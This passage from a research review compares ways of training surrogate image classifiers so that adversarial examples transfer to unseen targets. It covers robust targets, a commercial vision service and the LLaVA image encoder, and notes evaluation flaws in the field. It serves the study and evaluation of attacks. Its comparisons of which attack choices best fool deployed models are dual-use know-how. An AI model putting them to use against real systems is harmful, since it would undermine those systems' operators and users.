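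With a budget of 16/255 and momentum, Chen, Guo and colleagues tested both methods on ten targets. Some targets also served as supervising models, which would flatter the results. Averages over the six that never did are a fairer measure. Four of these are convolutional: ResNet-18, ResNet-101, VGG19 and Inception-v3. The other two, PVT-v2 and MobileViT, are transformers with some convolutional parts. The average success rates, in per cent, are:

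| Surrogate | Supervising model | Plain alignment, convolutional targets | Plain alignment, transformer targets | Spatial adversarial alignment, convolutional targets | Spatial adversarial alignment, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 52.3 | 36.9 | 52.3 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 76.3 | 56.9 | 86.9 | 72.9 |
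| ResNet-50 | ViT-B | 64.6 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Swin-B | 54.7 | 37.6 | 69.3 | 51.6 |
| ViT-B | None | 45.8 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| ViT-B | DenseNet-121 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| ViT-B | ViT-B | 45.5 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| ViT-B | Swin-B | 55.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 77.2 |

The new method beats plain alignment in every row. The paper's reported improvement of 25.5% to 39.1% for transfer from ResNet-50 to transformers is relative, and amounts to about 10 to 14 percentage points.

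Part of this gain does not come from imitating another model. Success rose by more than 15 points in both target groups even when the ResNet-50 surrogate was supervised by a copy of itself, with the two networks identical at the start of training (their outputs had a cosine similarity of 1.0000). Supervision by Swin-B, which has a different architecture and its own weights, helped no more than supervision by the copy.

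The adversarial term is a likely source of the extra gain. If a changed image does not fool the supervising model, the surrogate learns to resist that change, which is close to adversarial training with a soft label. This makes a slightly robust ResNet-50, like those of Springer and colleagues, a natural baseline, but Chen, Guo and colleagues do not include one.

Their ablation suggests that the adversarial loss matters, but it is unreliable evidence about the local loss. The reported average success rate is 45.8% with the global loss alone, 50.1% with the local loss added and 58.4% with the adversarial loss added instead. These runs are supposed to use ViT-B as the supervising model, but the 45.8% row repeats the results for plain alignment with ResNet-50. Plain alignment with ViT-B has a success rate of 53.5%, which would mean that adding the local loss lowered success. The complete method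 reached 63.9%, but half of its lead over the version without the clean-image local loss comes from one target, VGG19.

The method also adds less to an attack that is already strong. Chen, Guo and colleagues combined momentum and random resizing with a blurred gradient and changes to the image's frequencies. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack succeeded 86.2% of the time on average. Using the surrogate aligned with ViT-B raised the average to 88.2%, but lowered success against ViT-B, Swin-B and PVT-v2 by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

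### Does the supervising model's family decide which targets benefit?

On CIFAR-10 it appears to. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates with three different sets of supervising models and attacked them with momentum. An asterisk marks a target that was also a supervising model:

| Supervising models | DenseNet-121 | ConvMixer | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75 | 58.22 | 45.99 |
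| Four convolutional | 81.87 | 67.90 | 51.13 |
| Two convolutional, Swin-T and MLP-Mixer | 88.37 | 81.71 | 82.02* |
| Swin-T, MLP-Mixer, ConvMixer and ViT-S | 82.80 | 89.80* | 91.40* |

With four convolutional supervising models, success against the transformer rose by only about five points. The rates with an asterisk are weak evidence about hidden targets, but ConvMixer was hidden in both of the first two sets, and the mixed set did better against it by almost 14 points. The mixed set was also best against DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, so variety seems to help even when a uniform set would cover the target's family.

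In Chen, Guo and colleagues' model alignment experiments on ImageNet, by contrast, DenseNet-121 was the best supervising model for both surrogates and both groups of targets. Adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B and Swin-B more often when the ResNet-50 was aligned with DenseNet-121 than when it was aligned with the target itself. With their full method, the success rate against ViT-B was 30.5% when DenseNet-121 supervised the training and 24.3% when ViT-B did. Against Swin-B, the rates were 64.2% with DenseNet-121 and 41.9% with Swin-B.

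The length of training may explain the difference. A convolutional surrogate may have learned much of what its transformer supervisors use after 600 epochs on small images, but one epoch of fine-tuning may not be enough. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that matching a transformer's early features takes more ResNet layers than matching a ResNet's early features takes transformer layers, so aligning a transformer with a convolutional network should be easier than the reverse. The ViT-B surrogates, which gained a lot from convolutional supervisors, are consistent with this.

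Still, the two groups got opposite results when they aligned a ResNet-50 with a transformer. Alignment with ViT-B/16 lowered transfer to every target in Ma and colleagues' tests, but raised it to every target when Chen, Guo and colleagues re-ran plain alignment. The re-run used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the original 4/255, and Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness matters more at larger budgets and gradient similarity less. A transformer's soft labels might smooth a ResNet while making its gradients less similar to those of other networks, which would hurt transfer at 4/255 and help it at 16/255.

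Ma and colleagues trained their transformers with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, and their convolutional networks without any of these, whereas Chen, Guo and colleagues used downloaded weights. The harm Ma and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from the supervising model's training rather than its architecture.

### Attacking both models together

In Ma and colleagues' tests, aligning a surrogate with a supervising model worked better than attacking both models at once without fine-tuning. A joint attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, which averaged the two networks' raw scores, fooled VGG19 75.90% of the time and Inception-v3 60.11%. An attack on a single ResNet-50 aligned with ResNet-18 reached 90.60% and 71.42%. An attack on two aligned ResNet-50s also did better than a joint attack on four ordinary networks, by about 3 percentage points on VGG19 and 6 on Inception-v3.

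The results on transformers are harder to interpret. The joint attack fooled ViT-B/16 only 10.90% of the time, compared with 22.58% for the ordinary ResNet-50 alone and 19.16% for ResNet-18 alone. Adding a second model should not halve an attack's success rate, so the test conditions may have differed.

Chen, Guo and colleagues ran a joint attack on ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which belong to different families. Over the eight targets that were neither of these two, it succeeded 55.1% of the time. Their results for single aligned surrogates allow a comparison on the same eight:

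| Models under attack | Plain alignment | Spatial adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 aligned with ViT-B | 57.9 | 68.8 |
| ViT-B aligned with ResNet-50 | 58.5 | 84.6 |

Plain alignment is thus only about three points better than attacking the two models together. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it does worse against all three transformers among the eight targets. On Swin-B, for instance, it reaches 41.5%, compared with 50.4% for attacking both models together. The case for the more elaborate method is stronger, especially if the attacker fine-tunes the transformer and uses the convolutional network to supervise it.

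The joint attacks in these comparisons do not use random resizing or the other improvements that helped single surrogates, and neither paper attacks an aligned surrogate together with its supervising model. Yang, Xiao and Yu do not test a joint attack on the surrogate and supervising model, and Yang, Guo and colleagues' main experiments do not include one on their four supervising models. That omission matters most for common knowledge learning, because an attacker who already has four networks of different designs could attack them directly and avoid 600 epochs of training.

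## 2023 to 2026: do the gains reach unseen architectures and training recipes?

Almost all the success rates so far come from the people who built the surrogates. They picked the targets, the attack and the baselines, and many of their targets were older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, like the surrogates. Since 2023, larger comparisons have run the same tests on surrogates from different groups. Most trained surrogates still beat an ordinary network by a wide margin when the attack is plain PGD, but much of the lead disappears with a stronger attack, and some trained surrogates then do worse than the ordinary network.

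### What a fair test keeps apart

A target model is unseen only if it had no influence on how the surrogate was made. The target can influence the surrogate's architecture, training recipe, training data or choice of settings, and in each case the surrogate's adversarial examples appear to transfer better than they would to an unseen model.

The effect of architecture is easy to see with ordinary networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark called TA-Bench. In one test they ran SGM, the attack that favours gradients through skip connections, together with several other improvements and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They report the accuracy that the targets retain. The table turns this into error rates in per cent, so that a higher number means a better attack:

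| Surrogate | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | EfficientNetV2-M | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | DeiT-B | BEiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.28 | 92.08 | 70.58 | 71.48 | 51.68 | 52.36 | 63.18 | 52.34 |
| ViT-B | 71.68 | 63.60 | 62.76 | 66.34 | – | 71.24 | 84.40 | 76.74 |

A paper that tested the ResNet-50 only on VGG19 and Inception-v3 would report an average of about 95%. With the four transformers on the right, the same attack would score 55%. Results also differ among convolutional networks. The ResNet-50 fooled EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, which have newer convolutional designs, about 71% of the time. When a surrogate has supervising models, their families matter too, as with the MobileNets in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

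The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in training. Examples from ViT-B fooled BEiT-B 84.40% of the time but DeiT-B only 71.24%, less often than they fooled Swin-B, which has a different architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case with two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. At a budget of 4/255, PGD examples from the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and the reverse attack succeeded 5.6% of the time. So a test whose models all come from one library and share one set of augmentations probably overstates transfer to a network trained differently.

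In nearly every experiment, the surrogate and target share training data. Both usually learn from the same ImageNet photographs, so they can pick up the same accidental regularities.

Choosing a surrogate's settings on the test targets can also inflate its reported success. Suppose an attacker has ten saved versions of a surrogate that are all equally good against unseen models, and that the success measured on any particular set of targets varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version that scores best will, on average, look 4.6 points better than it is. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing on one set of models and testing on another, as Gubri and colleagues did when they chose ρ for sharpness-aware minimisation.

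A weak baseline can also make a result look too good. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared random resizing with a later attack that averages gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. Random resizing scored 65.38% with one copy, below the later attack's 68.62%, but 76.46% with 20 copies. Adversarial Weight Tuning also computes many gradients per step, so its results call for the same caution.

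### Four trained surrogates under one attack

TA-Bench includes four of the surrogates discussed above, all ResNet-50s: the slightly robust network of Springer and colleagues, the distribution-relevant one of Zhu and colleagues, LGV, and the Bayesian surrogate. Li and colleagues downloaded each group's released models. They selected 5,000 ImageNet validation images that the targets classified correctly, and ran every attack for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255. They also passed each altered image through the target's own resizing and cropping, which many earlier papers left out. This had a small effect, lowering the average error rate across targets from 13.84% to 12.21% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50.

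Their main innovation is to test each surrogate with two attacks. The simple one is PGD without its random start. The strong one uses momentum, and at each step it adds noise to the image, randomly drops half the patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the result. It needs no training and takes little extra time, because it computes about one gradient per step.

There are two sets of targets. The first has nine networks: VGG19, Inception-v3, EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt, four transformers and MLP-Mixer. Li and colleagues also used these to tune the attacks, on 500 separate images. The second set has 15 networks that played no part in the tuning, seven convolutional and eight transformers. Average error rates in per cent:

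| ResNet-50 surrogate | Simple attack, first 9 targets | Strong attack, first 9 targets | Simple attack, 15 new targets | Strong attack, 15 new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.21 | 64.30 | 10.05 | 47.62 |
| Slightly robust | 52.51 | 57.00 | 36.07 | 37.92 |
| Distribution-relevant | 51.45 | 48.90 | 34.24 | 31.20 |
| LGV | 25.16 | 68.18 | 21.63 | 49.21 |
| Bayesian | 36.60 | 72.91 | 31.82 | 52.87 |

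With the simple attack, adversarial examples made on any of the trained surrogates cause at least twice the error rate of those made on the ordinary network, on both sets of targets. This confirms the basic claim of all four papers under conditions their authors didn't choose (with one exception, below). The advantage extends to architectures unrelated to the surrogates.

Switching from the simple attack to the strong one raises the ordinary network's success rate by 52 points on the first nine targets, more than any kind of training does. The slightly robust surrogate gains only 4.5 points from the switch, and the distribution-relevant one loses 2.6, so both have lower rates than the ordinary network under the strong attack. With the better attack for each surrogate, the distribution-relevant surrogate reaches 51.45% and an unmodified ResNet-50 reaches 64.30%.

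A likely reason is that the strong attack and the training both steady the gradient. Noise, resizing and dropped patches vary the gradient from step to step, so the attack follows what stays constant, and a smoother surrogate has a steadier gradient from the start. If the attack already steadies the gradient, the surrogate's smoothness helps less, while any loss of gradient similarity to ordinary networks still hurts transfer. This is an interpretation, but the results at a larger budget fit it. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness matters more when the attack can change the image more. At 16/255, the strong attack reached 84.70% with the ordinary network, 85.34% with the distribution-relevant one, 89.07% with LGV and 90.33% with the slightly robust one, so the two surrogates that had fallen behind were ahead again. However, rates this high leave little room for any surrogate to stand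 out.

The comparison may also be unfair to the distribution-relevant surrogate. Li and colleagues chose the strong attack by trying many combinations on ten ordinary networks and keeping the one with the best average, so it suits ordinary surrogates. Zhu and colleagues had already found that some additions, including momentum, make their fine-tuned surrogate less effective. A search for the combination that best suits the distribution-relevant surrogate might have given a higher score, though it is unclear whether it would close the 13-point gap.

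The two methods that keep a lead, LGV and the Bayesian surrogate, both vary the surrogate's weights. Their leads are much smaller than with the simple attack. The Bayesian surrogate leads by 8.6 points on the first nine targets and 5.3 on the 15 new ones, and LGV leads by 3.9 and 1.6. The four people who wrote the benchmark also invented the Bayesian surrogate, and benchmarks that favor their creators' own method are common enough that this deserves some suspicion. However, they also reported that the slightly robust surrogate beats theirs by 16 points with the simple attack. They allowed theirs only one draw of the weights per step, the same as LGV, although its original design averages over several. The Bayesian surrogate also ranked ahead of LGV in their earlier paper, but there it averaged 91.33% over ten convolutional targets at the same budget. Here it reaches 36.60% with the simple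 attack, on targets that are mostly newer or not convolutional.

Neither TA-Bench nor the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues includes the meta-learned surrogate of Qin and colleagues or the surrogates that Ma and colleagues aligned with a second model. The gains reported for these surrogates still rest on tests by the researchers who proposed them and by direct competitors.

### A different surrogate for free

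An attacker can also replace ResNet-50 with a newer network from a public library. With the strong attack, an ordinary ViT-B raised the average error of the 15 new targets to 57.87% and an ordinary ConvNeXt-B raised it to 57.52%, compared with 52.87% for the Bayesian ResNet-50. Switching to either newer network added about 10 points over the ordinary ResNet-50, roughly twice the gain from the best surrogate training.

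Some of this is because the surrogates and targets have similar designs. The new targets include larger versions of ViT, DeiT, BEiT and ConvNeXt, which favours surrogates of those designs, while papers that test only on ResNets, VGGs and Inceptions favour surrogates of those older designs. But a real attacker expects to face current networks more often than those of 2015, and in the SGM table above, ViT-B does respectably even on old convolutional targets, where its lowest rate was 63.60% against Inception-v3.

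The best score on the new targets, 69.19%, came from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B and an attack that changes how gradients flow backward through the activation functions. The obvious next step would be to use this attack with a ViT or ConvNeXt trained for transfer, which Li and colleagues left to future work. Chen, Guo and colleagues did align a ViT-B with convolutional networks and saw larger gains than with a ResNet-50, though the attack in those tests used only momentum.

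*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) helps show how weak the usual baselines are. The review collected more than a hundred transfer attacks in six categories, none of which is specifically for trained surrogates. It tested attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and some did badly compared with established baselines. Momentum, which many surrogate papers use as the attack to beat, fooled the review's ViT 14.5% of the time and Swin 28.1%. Among the attacks it describes that change the gradient computation, GRA did best, with 46.3% and 70.9% on the same targets. A new surrogate that raises success against a transformer from 15% to 40% therefore improves on momentum, but may not improve on what an attacker can already do with an ordinary network. The review compares attacks only within a category, so its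 results don't show how much a better surrogate would add to GRA.

### Convolutional surrogates against a transformer

The second benchmark uses the larger budget of 16/255 and a different selection of surrogates. Zhao and colleagues ran 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, gave each attack enough steps to converge, and stripped every method down to its core idea, so that a trained surrogate faces plain PGD. Among the methods are two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one with a training budget in the ℓ2 norm, as in Springer and colleagues' paper, and one with a limit on each pixel (ℓ∞). They also include the dark surrogate model of Yang, Xiao and Yu, which learned from soft labels, and the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, which adjusts settings of the architecture and leaves the weights alone. Success rates in per cent:

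| ResNet-50 surrogate | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary | Random resizing, 5 copies | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | PGD | 99.1 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | PGD | 77.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 |
| Dark surrogate | PGD | 95.7 | 90.8 | 57.3 | 27.3 |
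| Intrinsic Adversarial Attack | PGD | 99.5 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 50.2 |

The ViT misclassified 5.3% of the images before any attack, and the rates include those.

Among convolutional networks, the evidence for trained surrogates is strong when they are compared with plain PGD. All but the ℓ∞ surrogate beat it on all three convolutional targets. The evidence is mixed when the comparison is with random resizing using five copies of the image. The ordinary network already reaches 99% on DenseNet-121 and VGG19, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The methods differ clearly only on Inception-v3, where the ℓ2 surrogate leads by 19 points.

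The dark surrogate drops furthest, doing worse on all four targets than an ordinary ResNet-50 with random resizing. Yang, Xiao and Yu got their best results by combining the surrogate with resizing and other improvements, so this comparison doesn't test the method in its strongest form. But for someone with time for only one change, resizing is the better choice, and it requires no training run.

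There is good evidence that adversarial training helps transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer, and less evidence for other methods. The ℓ2 surrogate triples the success rate of plain PGD on ViT-B/16, and the ℓ∞ surrogate does better still, although it is worse than an ordinary network on DenseNet-121 and VGG19. Springer and colleagues had found the same pattern with targeted attacks, using different images and targets. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore has a difficult choice, because the surrogate that is best against a ViT is among the worst against a VGG. The TA-Bench results are a further reason for caution, since the large gain there also came with the simple attack and became a loss with the strong one.

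Zhao and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each surrogate's outputs were from DenseNet-121's. It was 14.8 for the ordinary ResNet-50, 15.9 for the dark surrogate, 16.0 for the ℓ2 surrogate and 22.4 for the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, whose modified network classified only 34.9% of the test images correctly. The surrogates that fooled DenseNet-121 more often agreed with it less. There are too few surrogates to establish a general rule, but the result fits poorly with the idea that examples transfer because the two models' outputs agree. It also supports Qin and colleagues' decision to leave accuracy out of their training objective.

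### Targets trained to resist attacks

Robustly trained targets are where most of the gains stop. Zhao and colleagues tested their surrogates on three adversarially trained networks, two with a per-pixel training limit (AT and FD) and one with an ℓ2 limit (AT2). These networks misclassify a fifth of the images without any attack, so the first row of the table is essential for reading the others. Error rates in per cent:

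| ResNet-50 surrogate | AT | FD | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.2 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 67.6 |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 62.0 | 53.4 | 87.3 |
| Dark surrogate | 22.7 | 19.1 | 62.3 |
| Intrinsic Adversarial Attack | 23.0 | 19.5 | 65.5 |

The attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 had no measurable effect on AT, and its 22.1% "success rate" consists of errors that AT would have made anyway. The dark surrogate and the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack add less than one point to those errors, and the ℓ2 surrogate adds 2.6. Only the ℓ∞ surrogate is effective, and its training limit was twice as large as those of AT and FD. All the attacks succeed more often against AT2, presumably because a change of 16/255 on every pixel has a far greater ℓ2 length than the network learned to withstand.

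TA-Bench reports a similar result for three robust networks with newer architectures, a ConvNeXt and two transformers, at 8/255. With the strong attack, the average error was 5.83% for the ordinary ResNet-50, 6.75% for LGV, 7.03% for the Bayesian surrogate, 11.68% for the distribution-relevant one and 13.63% for the slightly robust one. Some of this error would again occur without any attack, but probably not much more than 2.83%, the error under the weakest attack in the comparison. The ranking is almost the reverse of the one on undefended targets. The Bayesian surrogate, which came first on those targets, gains only about a point over the ordinary network here, while the distribution-relevant and slightly robust surrogates, which had fallen behind the ordinary network, now lead.

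The surrogates that work on adversarially trained targets have mostly been adversarially trained themselves, so this hardly counts as transfer to an unseen training recipe. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer among four adversarially trained classifiers (a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B) with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted only images that every model under comparison classified correctly without an attack, so ordinary errors were not mistaken for successful attacks. PGD examples from the robust ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin fooled the robust ResNet-50 between 6.8% and 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. A direct attack on the robust ResNet-50 succeeded 32.2% of the time, so transfer from the other architectures reached more than a fifth of the direct attack's success rate. From Swin-B to ViT-B, it reached about a third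 (13.6% compared with 42.0%).

In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, OPS, an attack that transforms the input image, did best with ordinary networks. Between robust classifiers it averaged 5.9%, and plain PGD averaged 5.8%, so a more sophisticated attack seems to add very little when both the surrogate and the target are robust. They explain this with maps that show which pixels each network is sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps of ordinary networks look like scattered noise and have little in common, while those of robust networks concentrate on the object in the picture.

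The distribution-relevant surrogate is the exception, because it did well on the robust targets without any adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues had reported high success against lightly defended networks. In the benchmark, its attacks also succeeded against properly defended networks, but much less often.

A defence against transfer attacks can also fail because it was designed against ordinary surrogates. PubDef is a network trained on adversarial examples from 24 public pretrained models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 48.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the dark surrogate, 93.9% for the ℓ2 surrogate and 95.7% for the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack. The perturbation budget was four times the one in PubDef's own evaluation, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it works at the smaller budget. Random resizing with the ordinary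 network reached 85.5%, so much of the increase doesn't depend on a specially trained surrogate.

### When the surrogate is the whole result

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also object to the most common protocol in the field, in which everyone attacks from one ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and any wrong label counts. They argue that it overestimates transfer, and their evidence is a table in which they change the surrogate and keep everything else. Success rates in per cent, all against ordinary targets:

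| Attack | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 8.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 65.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| OPS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 83.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| PGD | Adversarially trained Swin-B | 79.0 | 68.0 | 71.4 | 95.6 |
| OPS | Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 97.2 | – | 92.8 | 96.6 |

Plain PGD averages 6.2% success with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 78.5% with the robust Swin-B. The second average includes the ordinary Swin-B as a target, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. Without it, the average is 72.8%, still slightly above the 71.9% that OPS, the best of seven attacks, achieves from the ResNet-50. Comparing these results without accounting for the surrogate could make PGD look like a first-rate transfer attack.

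When researchers compare attack algorithms, the surrogate is a confounder, so a fair comparison has to hold it fixed or, better, repeat the test with several surrogates. Research on surrogate training studies the surrogate's effect itself, so the robust Swin-B result is relevant here. Its adversarial examples fool a ViT 71.4% of the time, which counts as success for an attacker. This is good evidence for the main idea of this line of work, that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack.

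Wang, Zheng and colleagues also worry that a change of 16/255 may damage the picture so much that any network would fail, even if it shared no weakness with the surrogate. Their first row of results is evidence against the simplest version of this, since PGD from the ResNet-50 had the same budget and rarely fooled other networks. However, the budget is only an upper limit, and some surrogates use more of it than others. Zhao and colleagues report the signal-to-noise ratio of the altered images, which implies a typical change per pixel, on the scale of 0 to 255, of about 10 for PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, 11 for the ℓ2 surrogate and 15 for the ℓ∞ surrogate, which pushes nearly every pixel to the limit. Momentum on the ordinary network also changes pixels by nearly 15, but it fooled ViT-B/16 only 31.4% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the ℓ2 surrogate. The amount of distortion therefore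 doesn't explain the ℓ2 surrogate's success. The kind of distortion still could, if adversarially trained surrogates alter the visible content of the image and not just its fine texture.

To reduce these doubts, Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose four stricter tests:

- untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, which they treat as the main one
- targeted attacks at 16/255
- transfer between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture
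- counting only images that all the models classify correctly before the attack

All seven attacks transfer poorly from the ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD averages 2.8% success, Adversarial Weight Tuning 8.1% and OPS 14.3%. In the targeted test at 16/255, where the attack must produce a particular wrong label, OPS gets 11.7% and Adversarial Weight Tuning 0%. This test is unfair to Adversarial Weight Tuning, which reached the chosen label only 13.6% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself and so had little success to transfer. The settings listed for classifiers give ten steps, whereas Springer and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 300.

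Wang, Zheng and colleagues didn't run these tests on slightly robust surrogates or the fine-tuned ones, but older studies covered some of the same conditions. In Gubri and colleagues' tests at 4/255, sharpness-aware minimisation and slight adversarial training each nearly tripled the average success rate on ImageNet. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust surrogates did far better than an ordinary one in targeted attacks. These gains can't be an artefact of a large budget or an easy goal. But the degree of robustness matters. Adversarial examples from a fully robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 just 5.6% of the time at 4/255, so the robust Swin-B's very strong results might be quite different with the smaller budget.

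### Targets with other training data

Nearly all the tests above use only ImageNet. Peng and colleagues' radar comparison is still the clearest measurement of transfer when the attacker lacks the target's data, but it used an ordinary surrogate.

Attacking a commercial service tests transfer to a model whose training data and architecture are both unknown. Zhao and colleagues sent Google Cloud Vision 100 altered images per attack and counted any change in the top label. Plain PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 changed the label for 55 images, random resizing for 65, the dark surrogate for 64, the ℓ2 surrogate for 66, the ℓ∞ surrogate for 77 and the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack for 79. With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of four or five points, so random resizing, the dark surrogate and the ℓ2 surrogate can't be told apart, and their leads over PGD could be due to chance. The leads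 of the ℓ∞ surrogate and the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack over PGD, 22 and 24 points, are probably real.

The success count is lenient because it includes switches from one reasonable label to another, and many of the service's labels are close in meaning. But earlier tests on commercial services by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues had results in the same direction, so there is fair evidence that some trained surrogates keep an advantage on systems with private training data. For several of the methods, only the original group ran these comparisons.

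Large pretrained models differ even more from the usual setting. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images by combining an image encoder with a language model. They kept the language model fixed and switched the encoder between an ordinary CLIP encoder and three versions trained to resist attacks. Examples made with the ordinary encoder transferred weakly to the robust ones. This matches the result for classifiers, although the attacker's task is easier here because the attacker knows every part of the target except the encoder.

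### Training time against slight adversarial training

An attacker can download a slightly robust ResNet-50 for free, so methods that take more work should beat it. The distribution-relevant surrogate takes nearly a week of fine-tuning and doesn't convincingly do so. On TA-Bench, it was a point behind the slightly robust network with the simple attack and 8 points behind with the strong one. At 16/255 with the simple attack, it was ahead by 86.57% to 84.82%. On robust targets, the two were within about two points of each other.

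LGV and the Bayesian surrogate compare well when someone has to train the surrogate, because they add little computation. Slight adversarial training on ImageNet takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, whereas LGV adds only about 8% to an ordinary run and the Bayesian surrogate roughly 15%. With the strong attack at 8/255, the Bayesian surrogate beat the slightly robust one by 15.9 points on the first nine targets and 15.0 on the new ones. With the simple attack, it lost by 15.9 and 4.3 points, respectively. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the attack, and a sensible attacker would use the strong one.

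None of these results compare the methods at equal compute. The benchmarks use each group's finished models regardless of training time, and the compute figure for slight adversarial training assumes training from scratch. An attacker could instead adversarially fine-tune an ordinary ResNet-50 for a few epochs. A proper test would start every method from that network, give each the same number of gradient computations, choose settings on a separate group of models, and run the strong attack against convolutional networks, transformers and robust targets that none of the methods had used.
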